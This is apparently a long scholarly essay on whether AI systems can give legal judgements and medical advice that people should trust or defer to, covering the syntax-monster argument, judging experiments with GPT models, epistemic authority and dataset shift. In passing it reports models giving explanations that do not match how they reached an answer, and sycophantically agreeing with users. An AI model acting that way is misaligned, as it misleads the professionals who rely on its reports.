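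The argument is weakest where it moves from the monster to real systems. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster uses only patterns in text. Developers do train language models on patterns in text, but that does not show how a trained model reaches an answer. Law students also learn the law partly by studying what courts have done. When researchers suppressed the representation of preeclampsia inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer changed, which is good evidence that it had used the diagnosis. If a model's answer about the debt depended in the same way on an internal representation of the time limit, it would be odd to say that the rule had played no part.

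Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reply that such a system still only predicts what people will regard as correct, and that it "decides" only in a metaphorical sense. This reply describes what the developers trained the system to do, but doesn't show that the system can't use a rule to do it. However, a model can describe one method while using another, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, so the legal reasons in its answer are weak evidence that it used them. The argument is sound for the monster but unproven for AI systems in general, and nobody can yet tell from a well-written judgment whether a particular system is like the monster.

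### Whether the argument reaches advice to a client

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the monster could do other jobs. It could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because economists also base their forecasts on causes and correlations. It could even write the literary critic's review for tomorrow's newspaper, if the editor cares only about its content.

A lawyer's prediction about a lawsuit is like the economist's forecast. If a system has correctly predicted the results of many similar claims, the client can rely on it to decide whether suing is worth the cost, whatever its predictions are based on. The same is true of a statement of the law. If the monster always gave the answer that an excellent lawyer would give, the client would have very good evidence about the time limit. The client may also want reasons, to see what would change the answer, but can use the written reasons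 for that and check them against the statute.

Judges have an authority that lawyers lack. When a judge orders Tom to pay, he is entitled to ask what gives her the right. A lawyer only advises her client, who can ignore her. A lawyer's motives also do not matter when she argues in court, since advocates often present arguments they do not believe.

Advice about what a client should do is harder to separate from its rationale. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that collected 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can receive full compensation. For example, a supplier has promised goods to one buyer for £10,000, and another buyer offers £15,000. If the first buyer would lose £2,000, the supplier can pay that and still be £3,000 better off. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking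 the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time.

A record of court rulings could not show which model gave better advice, because both might describe the law correctly but give different weight to a promise. A client who received only the recommendation would not know that another model would probably have recommended the opposite. So this kind of advice does need a rationale, but for a more practical reason than Tom's. The client needs to know which values the recommendation assumes so they can decide whether they agree with them.

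### Motivating and justifying reasons

One reply to the syntax monster argument is that it requires the wrong kind of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a justifying (or normative) reason counts in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who gives blood because he suspects that he has a contagious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This motivating reason explains his act but does not justify it, because he could have had a test from his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

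A person can also have a poor motive for doing what there is good reason to do. Babic and colleagues imagine a judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in an American statute include wetlands. She may privately want to protect wetlands, but the strength of her interpretation depends on the evidence she cites, such as whether wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. They conclude that a decision can be justified even if nobody can find out what motivated the person who made it.

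In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) apply this to decisions by public bodies. An official defending a decision gives the institution's reasons, and her personal motives are irrelevant. They argue that an AI system's lack of motives does not matter if it can produce justifying reasons as good as a human official's. They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law requires the reasons the official actually considered, and that people can learn these by asking her.

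The law seems to care about motives to some extent. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal court would take notice if a trial judge had accepted a bribe, however good her written reasons were. Courts normally ignore a judge's motives because they assume she acted in good faith. The equivalent for an AI system would be evidence that nothing improper had influenced its output. If a system wrote an impeccable judgment against a claimant, but ruled in her favour when only her surname was changed, few people would let the judgment stand. A court could test the effect of changing the surname without knowing how the system works internally.

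This suggests a weaker requirement than Ebrahimi Afrouzi's: good written reasons and no sign of a bad basis behind them. This requirement is easier to check, but a judgement could pass a few such tests and still have a bad basis. It also doesn't follow that machines should write the justifications. Babic and colleagues want people to write them, because the facts a model learns from cannot determine which moral principles to adopt. They say a model might discover what most people think is right, but most people have sometimes been wrong, as many were about slavery.

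### Volokh's test of persuasion

The American law professor Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots*, would judge AI by its results, without regard to how it reaches them. In his test, an AI system and, say, ten average performers in a field all carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of ten experts marks the work without knowing which is the computer's. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. For a seat on the US Supreme Court, that means the average serious candidate, typically an experienced appeal judge.

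For questions of law, the panel would judge how persuasive each opinion is. Volokh reasons that a system able to write persuasive arguments for lawyers could write the best argument for each possible outcome of a case and then choose the most persuasive. If that argument convinces the expert panel, the panel has concluded that the outcome is correct. He would have courts first use the system to draft opinions for judges, and let it decide cases only if judges consistently found its drafts convincing. Volokh requires the system to give a written opinion, but not to report how it reached its result.

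Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that people could also write a persuasive justification for the Martian's rulings, but that this would not change what the rulings were based on. Human judges' reasons often don't fully justify their decisions. Part of the justification comes from the process, in which someone considers the arguments and decides on the basis of reasons. The process matters most when the law permits several outcomes and none is right in advance, because its fairness is then much of what makes the result right. Volokh could require a human judge to reconsider each AI decision from scratch, but then the AI would be redundant, and a busy judge might simply approve its opinion.

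This is a good argument against letting a system decide such open cases alone. It is less convincing where the law gives a clear answer, since a creditor who has clearly sued too late has little to gain from a more thoughtful process. Volokh can reply that delay and expense are also unfair, and that a cheap and fast system would help people who can't afford to go to court. Ebrahimi Afrouzi blames those problems on governments that underfund the courts.

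Persuasiveness is also imperfect evidence of correctness, and it is weaker evidence when the writer is more skilled. Suppose a system's opinion is as likely to be wrong as right before anyone reads it. If the system would persuade the panel 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, the panel's agreement raises the probability that the opinion is right to 75%. If a more eloquent system would persuade the panel 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement raises the probability only to about 53%. The panel would do better to read the strongest argument for each side before deciding, as judges do in an ordinary trial.

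### Whether human judges are any different

The Polish legal philosopher Bartosz Brożek and co-authors defend reasons written after the fact on the ground that human judges write them too. They divide the complaint that AI systems are black boxes into four problems:

- Opacity. People do not know which pattern led an algorithm to its answer. But they know even less about how a judge's mind works, and they accept her decisions.
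- Strangeness. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, which makes other minds seem transparent. An algorithm does not fit this scheme, so its decisions feel alien.
- Unpredictability. Nobody worries about how a system adds two numbers if it always gives the expected answer. But the point of using AI on large amounts of data is to get answers that people did not expect, and those make them uneasy.
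- Justification. Lawyers expect a decision to follow from reasoning. Psychological research suggests that decisions usually come first, from unconscious processes shaped by training and emotion, and that people find the reasons later.

Brożek and co-authors consider opacity a minor problem and think that justification is no longer a problem if people accept reasons constructed after the decision. In their view, strangeness and unpredictability remain problems, and strangeness, rather than opacity, creates the need for explanations. They propose a system with an intuitive part, which learns from past cases and suggests a decision, and a rational part, which searches for a legal justification for it. If the rational part finds none, it rejects the decision and the intuitive part tries again.

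That veto would block decisions with no legal support. It would do little in hard cases, where a competent lawyer can find a respectable argument for either side and people most want to know what decided the outcome. The comparison with human minds is also a weaker argument for AI than it seems. Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that if judges' reasons are often inventions, that is as much a ground for reforming the courts as for using AI. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also argues that a brain's physical processes should be compared to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, not to its statistical reasoning. On this view, judges consciously reason about what ought to happen, whatever their neurons are doing.

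Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, finds that people differ from AI in what happens after they give a reason. The standard evidence that people invent their reasons comes from experiments on "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. But when they later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another experiment, participants received false feedback about their opinion of a policy. Many accepted it and still held the changed opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

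Peters concludes that giving a reason can commit a person to it, even if she originally made it up. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, people will criticise her for inconsistency. She knows this, so she tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. A post hoc explanation of an AI system does not influence the system in this way. In Peters' example, an opaque system that predicts reoffending uses ethnicity, but a separate program explains its predictions by age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the data. The explanation is false and will stay false until a programmer corrects it. People may still trust it as they would trust a person's reason.

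Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and he knows of no study that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. His argument also does little for the first person affected. If a judge invents a reason for ruling against Tom and then applies it consistently to everyone else, later litigants can predict how the judge will rule, but Tom still lost for a reason other than the one he was given. And if the invented reason is a bad one, applying it consistently does not make the later rulings better.

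The argument applies less well to language models than to the programs Peters had in mind. A model's own words become part of its input as a conversation goes on, so a reason it gives can affect its later answers. That influence normally ends with the conversation, so it doesn't carry over to the next litigant's case. A court could supply the earlier rulings each time and test whether the model followed them, but then the court would be enforcing the consistency that is supposed to come from a judge's sense of commitment.

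### The duty to state reasons

Legal systems have rules about the reasons a judge must give, and don't rely on her conscience alone. European courts treat the duty to state reasons as part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A judge must address the arguments that could determine the result, but need not answer every point. How much she must write depends on the case, and sometimes she can adopt a lower court's reasoning.

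Suppose the creditor's lawyer produces a letter in which the debtor acknowledged the debt, and argues that it restarted the time limit. A judgment that dismissed the claim without mentioning the letter would probably breach the duty, even if the letter had no legal effect. The European duty is formal, in that it requires the judge to give reasons but does not require them to be correct. Brazil and Mexico require more detailed and robust reasoning.

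A judge's reasons let the losing side decide whether to appeal, and give the appeal court something to review. They show the parties that the judge considered their arguments, and help people accept rulings they dislike. Because the public can read them, they make it harder for the judge to rule on a whim. Babic and colleagues add that having to write a justification can make a decision-maker stop and think, and that giving one can be a way of respecting the person who loses.

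An AI-written judgment could serve some of these purposes well. For example, the creditor can appeal against a bad argument about the letter whoever wrote it. But the argument doesn't show that a judge thought about the letter, and a judge who signed the draft without working through it did not stop to think. If she instead checks the draft against the documents and adopts its reasons as her own, she can answer for the decision, and it no longer matters much whether the system that wrote the draft resembles the syntax monster.

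Juries are a problem for the view that a valid decision always needs stated reasons, because they deliberate in secret and usually give none. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this a powerful objection and is not sure how to answer it. One possible answer is that juries decide questions of fact, for which causes and correlations are suitable grounds, but this answer would also make it harder to rule out AI jurors. European human rights law allows some decisions without written reasons if the convicted person attended the hearings and could understand the result from the arguments. The parties' ability to understand and challenge a decision seems to matter more here than written reasons.

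### Judges and language models on the same case

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case and compared its decisions with those of 31 US federal judges who had decided the same case in an earlier study by other researchers. In the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

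| | Influenced by precedent | Influenced by sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strongly | No |
| Law students | Yes | No |
| Federal judges | No | Yes |

Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, with little success. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules strictly and sets aside other considerations.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Silicon Formalism*, compared the newer GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend. Versions of the case varied in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. GPT-5 gave the legally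 correct answer every time. The judges made mistakes under both rules and standards. They followed the law more often under a rule, but that difference could have been due to chance.

These results show that the models' decisions depended on the legally relevant facts and not on how likeable the parties were. They also complicate the idea that an AI judge merely predicts what human judges would do, because GPT-4o would have predicted these judges' decisions poorly. This is possibly because models learn from published judgments, in which judges cite precedents and seldom admit to sympathy. The models may therefore have picked up the reasons judges state but not their unstated motives. But the experiments measured outcomes, and the syntax monster could match any outcome, so they cannot show that a model has a rationale of its own.

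They also do not show that a stricter judge is a better one. GPT-4o decided like the students, and Posner and Saran remark that most people would not consider students qualified to be judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's suggestion that the judges' willingness to depart from rules, an apparent weakness, is a strength. It could be, if the judges were departing from a rule to prevent an injustice. But they may have been favouring people they liked, and we cannot tell which from the experiment.

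The results should also be treated with some caution because the 31 judges were split among four versions of one case, so only about eight considered each. A busy judge may also take less care over an exercise than over a real appeal. A score of 100% is meaningful only if every version had one correct answer, which is easier to accept for a rule than for a standard. Posner himself does not expect AI to replace human judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture he gave in April 2026.

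Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and fairness on a much larger scale. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions on short written cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. They found that the models did not balance the legal rule against what would be fair in the circumstances.

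The lawyer with the old debt may want a strict model, because a time limit is a rule and sympathy for her client will not extend it. If the claim depended instead on whether her client had acted within a "reasonable" time, she would learn much less from a model's record of following rules.

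## Whether an AI judgement should replace the professional's own

A professional may have good grounds for relying on an AI system but disagree with its answer. She can then adopt the answer and set her own reasons aside, or weigh the answer together with everything else she knows. Philosophers have debated the same choice for people who consult human experts, and some now apply that debate to AI.

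### The argument for replacement

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than oneself to judge a subject that its view deserves special weight. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons, not merely be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The person may remember her own reasons, but she stops basing her belief on them.

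The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. If a source is right more often than you are and you always follow it, your error rate falls to the source's. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, explains why a compromise seems worse. If an authority is 78% confident of something and you mix in your own doubts, you end up less confident than the authority, even though it is assumed to be the better judge.

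Suppose a system reads 95% of scans correctly, a radiologist reads 85% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 scans, they will disagree on about 1,850. The system will be right on about 1,425 of those and the radiologist on about 425.

| What the radiologist does | Scans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own reading | 8,500 |
| Always follows the system | 9,500 |
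| Overrides the system in half of their disagreements, chosen at random | 9,000 |
| Overrides it in 200 disagreements and is right in 150 | 9,600 |

The third row supports Raz, since the professional makes 500 fewer correct judgements when she overrides the system at random. But the last row shows that she can do better than the system if she chooses well when to override it. An override helps on average whenever she is more likely than not to be right in that kind of case. The track-record argument therefore holds only if she cannot tell which cases those are.

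The philosopher Arnon Keren raised another difficulty, which is that a person forming a belief can suspend judgement, whereas Raz's example of deciding whether to sell shares leaves only two options. Keren thinks people should suspend judgement in at least some of their disagreements with an expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, so it is still best to do as the expert does. Her reply works for a system that reports when a scan is too unclear to judge, but not for one that has to label every scan "cancer" or "no cancer". A radiologist using the second kind of system may do better to suspend judgement and order another test.

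The source must also be much better than the person consulting it. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, notes that someone who is right 78% of the time would not normally treat a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority. A specialist may be nearly as accurate as her AI system, and Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, discusses conflicts between the two as disagreements between peers. According to the systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, two equally experienced physicians who disagree learn to explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's mistakes. But a physician cannot do this with a system that gives no reasons.

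In law, the argument often does not apply because many answers are hard to score. It does apply to matters of record, such as whether a case exists. If a lawyer remembers a case that a good legal database does not contain, she should doubt her memory.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Zagzebski's argument depends on which source is more likely to be right, so it seems to apply to machines. She accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver, but thinks human authority is stronger because it involves trust between people. Other philosophers say an authority must have beliefs and pass them on through testimony. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack.

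The philosopher Rico Hauswald avoids this problem by defining authority in terms of its function. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald counts something as an authority if facts about it are such strong evidence for a claim that a person should accept the claim. An AI system with an excellent record could meet this definition without believing anything. Bell objects that the definition reduces authority to reliability, since tree rings would also meet it by indicating a tree's age.

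Bell may be right about the word "authority", but his objection makes little difference to what a user should do. A forester who has counted a tree's rings should give up her earlier guess about its age, whether or not the rings are an authority. Bell would leave the concept as it is and reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, except where the differences matter. Someone choosing between two systems would then ask the same questions she would ask about two experts, such as how good their track records are, what might bias them, and whether other experts agree.

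*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate they are, because expertise requires understanding. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) describes understanding, on this account, as including the ability to recognise that something is true, appreciate the significance of truth, and act on what one knows. The experiment on Claude's internal representation of preeclampsia suggests that a model can connect symptoms through a diagnosis, but not that it appreciates the significance of truth.

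The paper proposes that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own work can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A patient would then have reason to defer to the doctor and the system together. This fits the earlier point that the reliability of a diagnosis depends on the user as well as the machine. However, the proposal gives the doctor little help when she and the system disagree, because the hybrid has no single opinion until she decides how to handle the disagreement.

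Authority may not require expertise. Jäger repeats the philosopher Michel Croce's example of a grandmother who knows little about fish but is an authority for her grandchild on how they breathe. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, likewise say that comparing AI to human experts is meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

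### Whether medicine should treat AI as a tool

Kerasidou and Kerasidou reject the claim that AI has authority in medicine for other reasons. They start from Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from skill in a good method of inquiry, not from having many true beliefs. A doctor can tell a patient what counts as a good reason to accept a treatment and how strong the evidence is. The patient also contributes evidence, such as what the pain feels like and whether a longer life would be worth more side effects.

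They argue that medicine aims to find causes. Researchers form hypotheses, test them, and try to learn why something happens as well as that it happens. Machine learning, by contrast, finds correlations that hold in a particular set of data. They conclude that as long as medicine aims to find causes, AI cannot be an authority in it, but can be a useful tool like a stethoscope or a scanner.

Lithium, London's example, is an obvious problem for this argument because doctors prescribe it without knowing how it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close such gaps with research, including randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them. They also follow Alvarado in saying that accepting something merely because it works is a practical choice and doesn't give us a reason to think it true.

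The answer only partly succeeds. A randomised trial can show that lithium causes improvement without showing how, and a trial could likewise show that using an AI system causes patients to live longer. Some medical questions can also be answered without knowing a cause. A radiologist can tell whether a spot is cancer from a reliable sign that has no causal explanation, just as a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings without knowing why they form. The argument is stronger when a system recommends a treatment, because a factor that merely accompanies recovery may not help cause it.

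Calling AI a tool also doesn't settle how far a doctor should defer to it. A thermometer is a tool, but its reading replaces a nurse's own judgement almost completely. If she feels a patient's forehead and guesses that there is no fever, she should drop the guess when a good thermometer reads 39°C.

The choice of label may still affect how doctors behave. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study about melanoma, warns that once clinicians regard AI as an "expert guide", they will find it hard to justify ignoring its output. Some philosophers, including Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, have argued that doctors must defer to a system that outperforms them. The law need not impose the same duty, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) denies that greater average accuracy is enough to create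 one. The obstetricians and midwives in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024) wanted a reliable system to draw on in their own decisions and did not regard it as an authority over them.

### What replacement would lose

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but denies that their outputs should replace the user's reasons. He takes three objections from the debate about human authorities and argues that each is more serious for AI.

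Authorities do not know everything. Jäger illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet along a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, although he may have had good reasons for his own plan that the instructor had not considered. Lange thinks that people are even more likely to assume that an AI system has taken everything into account, because its record makes it look infallible.

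The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also objects that someone raised among extremists will choose extremist authorities and then have no independent reasons to question them. Jäger replies that these extremists only seem to be authorities, since they are not better placed to know the truth. But a hospital could still face the same practical problem. If it checks its AI system against its doctors' final diagnoses, and the doctors always follow the system, the check will show perfect agreement even if many of the diagnoses are wrong. Lange adds that an AI system gives few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherent reasoning, that help people detect a bad human authority. That is truer of a system that only produces a flag than of a chatbot, whose answers can contradict one another.

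A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an opaque verdict also loses good reasons, and with them any medical account of why the patient has the disease. She may not learn much from her mistakes either. Jäger points out that good teachers want their pupils to see where their own reasons were right or wrong, not to swap them for the teacher's opinion. A junior doctor who always adopts the system's answer does not learn this about her own reasoning.

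According to Popowicz, Zagzebski responds to such worries by arguing that people sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their evidence, and that truth matters more. This is a good answer if the doctor handles her own evidence badly, but if she handles it well, using it will bring her more true beliefs, so she does not have to choose.

### Lange's four reasons to withhold deference

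Lange prefers what he calls a total evidence view, in which an AI output is a contributory reason that the user weighs together with her other reasons. He turns this into the rule that the user should defer to a system that qualifies as an authority, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations.

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, as a child's scan does if the tests covered only adults.
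- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The radiologist may have noticed that it often mistakes old scars for tumours.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. This could be a second system, or a colleague who specialises in the disease.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The lawyer may have a letter in which the debtor acknowledged the debt.

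The rule is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. When none of the four situations arises, the doctor defers, as Zagzebski would also tell her to do. Zagzebski allows exceptions too. She says Catholics may conclude that the Church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching, though those who concluded this very often would have less reason to treat the Church as an authority.

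The important difference is that Lange's doctor still uses her own reasons. She compares them with the system's output each time, so she is more likely to notice when something is wrong. Not deferring to the system does not always mean following her own opinion. If the system and a specialist colleague disagree, for example, it may be sensible to order another test.

Lange expects his view to protect doctors from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert to these four situations. He also thinks it gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when deference is a mistake. The prediction about skills is less certain, because if the four situations are rare, doctors will defer almost every time and may slowly lose the knowledge they need to recognise the exceptions. A hospital could reduce this risk by having doctors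 record their own findings before they see the AI's output.

Lange thinks that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to find out when one of the four situations has arisen. Narrow systems for medical imaging come closest, provided they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

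### A worked disagreement

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a spot on a patient's lung is cancer. An AI system, which is nine times as likely to flag a cancer as a harmless spot, then flags it. Later she finds a scan that the system never saw, taken at another hospital several years earlier, in which the spot was the same size. Assume that harmless spots are ten times as likely as cancers to stay the same size for that long.

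It is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that the patient has cancer with the chance that he does not. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

After the flag: 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%

After the old scan: 2.25 × 1/10 = 0.225, which is a probability of 0.225 / 1.225 ≈ 18%

The second step assumes that the old scan and the flag are independent, meaning that the system flags unchanged cancers as often as growing ones, and unchanged harmless spots as often as growing harmless ones. If they are, the doctor should think the spot is probably harmless, although an 18% chance of cancer is still high enough to justify a cheap follow-up scan. If she had let the flag replace her own reasons, she would have believed the patient had cancer.

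A plain flag cannot replace the doctor's initial estimate, because what a flag means depends on the base rate. A system that reported a well-tested probability for patients like this one could replace that estimate, but it would still not have the old scan.

The doctor's own evidence can also be useful when she and the system agree. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argued that two independent reasons support a belief better than one. If the doctor had found a symptom twice as common in patients with cancer as in those without it, instead of the reassuring old scan, the probability of cancer would have risen from 69% to about 82%. Under strict preemption, she would have to ignore the symptom.

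The calculation fails if the system had already used the old scan. Suppose the developer had connected the system to both hospitals' archives, and its output of nine to one in favour of cancer now gave the combined strength of all the evidence. Since the old scan counts ten to one against cancer, the system's other evidence must be ninety to one in favour.

| | System never saw the old scan | System already used the old scan |
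|---|---|---|
| Strength of the system's other evidence | 9 | 90 |
| Effect of the old scan | × 1/10 | × 1/10 |
| Combined strength | 0.9 | 9 |
| Probability of cancer, starting from 20% | 18% | 69% |

In the right-hand column, the doctor should stop at 69%. If she multiplies by 1/10 again, she counts the old scan twice and wrongly reassures the patient.

Defenders of preemption argue that people should set their own reasons aside because they might otherwise count the same evidence twice. Jäger doubts that this argument works. If a person learns that an authority holds a belief partly because of some reason, he says, that fact is different from the reason itself, and it is hard to see why she could not combine the two. They are different facts, as he says, but they are not independent evidence, so she cannot combine them by multiplying as if they were.

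Real cases often fall between the two columns. The system may not have seen the old scan but may have detected calcium in the spot, which can also suggest that the spot is harmless. The old scan then adds less than it would alone. If it counts only three to one against cancer, the probability of cancer is about 43%. A developer could report how often the system's flags are right for spots that have stayed the same size, so that the doctor would not have to guess how much the two pieces of evidence overlap.

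### When professionals misjudge what the system has seen

Lange's fourth situation depends on what the user thinks the system has considered, and professionals may be too ready to believe that the system missed something. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), an interview study of cardiac care, clinicians who disagreed with the AI questioned its accuracy before their own, because the technology was new and they had more confidence in themselves. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, a 2022 survey, 82.5% of students agreed that a physician's judgement should prevail over that of a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

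Neither finding proves that the doctors or students were wrong. The survey question did not say that the algorithm was more accurate than the physician. The cardiac clinicians found serious heart disease in scans that the AI reported as normal or low risk, and one of those patients was referred for bypass surgery. But people tend to remember such successes, and a doctor who dismisses a correct warning may not learn of the mistake for years.

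Suppose a doctor overrides an AI system 40 times because she thinks she has evidence it lacked. Assume she is right 80% of the time when the evidence really is new to the system, and 20% of the time when it is not. She would then be right about 32 times if the evidence was always new to the system, but only about 8 times if it never was.

| | Evidence was new in 10 of 40 cases | Evidence was new in 30 of 40 cases |
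|---|---|---|
| Correct if she overrides | 14 | 26 |
| Correct if she defers | 26 | 14 |

In the left-hand column, she would have done better to follow Zagzebski and defer every time. Lange's rule is correct in principle, since new evidence should change her mind, but she applies it badly. Experiments are needed to find out how often real overrides are right, and therefore which column is closer to practice.

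The rule would be safer with a stricter test. Before overriding a system because she thinks it missed something, a doctor should be able to name the finding, check that the system did not receive it, and say roughly how strongly it counts for or against the disease. The old scan passes this test. A feeling that the spot does not look like cancer fails if it comes from the same image the system examined, because it is a second opinion on the same evidence. Its value depends on the doctor's skill at reading such images. A hunch from meeting the patient is harder to classify, because it may reflect something real that no scan records, but the doctor will rarely know how much weight it deserves.

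Checking the inputs is simple for a system that receives only an image, but less conclusive for a language model that receives the whole medical record. The doctor knows the model had access to the old scan report, but not whether the report affected the answer. The doctor can remove the report and see whether the answer changes, but this is only a crude test.

Lange also suggests giving the system the new evidence and asking again, but Bell mentions that language models tend to be sycophantic, giving users the answers they want to hear. If the lawyer tells a chatbot that its answer about the debt must be wrong because of the letter, it may agree whether or not the letter has any legal effect. She will learn more if she starts a new conversation, describes the letter along with the other facts, and does not reveal which answer she hopes for. If the new answer is that the letter restarted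 the time limit, she can check that against the statute.

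## Whether measured accuracy holds for the case at hand

A system's accuracy is an average over the cases in a test, but a professional has to decide about one case. Suppose an AI system reads 98% of chest scans correctly when the patient's lungs are unscarred, and 68% when they have old scars. If 90% of the patients in the test had unscarred lungs, its overall accuracy is 95%.

| | Unscarred lungs | Scarred lungs | All patients |
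|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct readings | 8,820 | 680 | 9,500 |
| Errors | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 68% | 95% |

Almost two thirds of the errors occur in the tenth of patients who have scarred lungs. If her patient is one of them, the radiologist should expect the system to be wrong about one time in three. The 95% figure was calculated correctly, but it would mislead her in this case.

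She might want a more specific figure, for patients with scarred lungs who are also the same age as her patient and had the same type of scan, but the test will include fewer of them. With 1,000 patients, a measured accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and with 30 patients the margin is about 17. A figure for patients this similar to hers may therefore be too uncertain to use.

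### Why a correct figure can stop applying

Dataset shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is now used for. The simplest kind is a change in the mix of patients. If half the patients at a hospital near an old asbestos factory have scarred lungs, the same system will be only 83% accurate there, even though its accuracy for patients with scarring and for those without is unchanged. A hospital that knew the system's accuracy for each group could have predicted this from its own records. Accuracy within a group can also change, for example when a new scanner produces images unlike those the system was trained on.

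A system can also score well by using a feature that accompanies the disease in the test data but isn't a sign of it. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the system may learn to recognise that machine's images. It would still score well on other scans from the same hospital, but it would do worse at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody.

Measured accuracy may also no longer hold once medical practice changes. The pneumonia models' predictions held only while hospitals kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. An AI system can itself change practice. If its warnings lead doctors to treat patients early and fewer of them deteriorate, correct warnings will start to look like false alarms. Developers also update their models, and *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, adds that performance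 is often unstable even within a named version.

The right legal answer depends on date and place, so an unchanged tool's answers can become outdated, and accuracy in one jurisdiction may not carry over to another. Williams cites a New York judge who complained of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, such as ignoring binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

A test can miss faults of this kind. The time limit for suing over most simple contract debts is six years in England and five in Scotland. A tool that applied the English limit to Scottish debts would still give the right answer for every claim less than five or more than six years old. A short test might include no claims in between, but the lawyer's client could have one.

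### The Epic sepsis model

One well-documented failure involved a sepsis prediction model that the company Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), they reported an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, but the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients (MedCity News, 2021).

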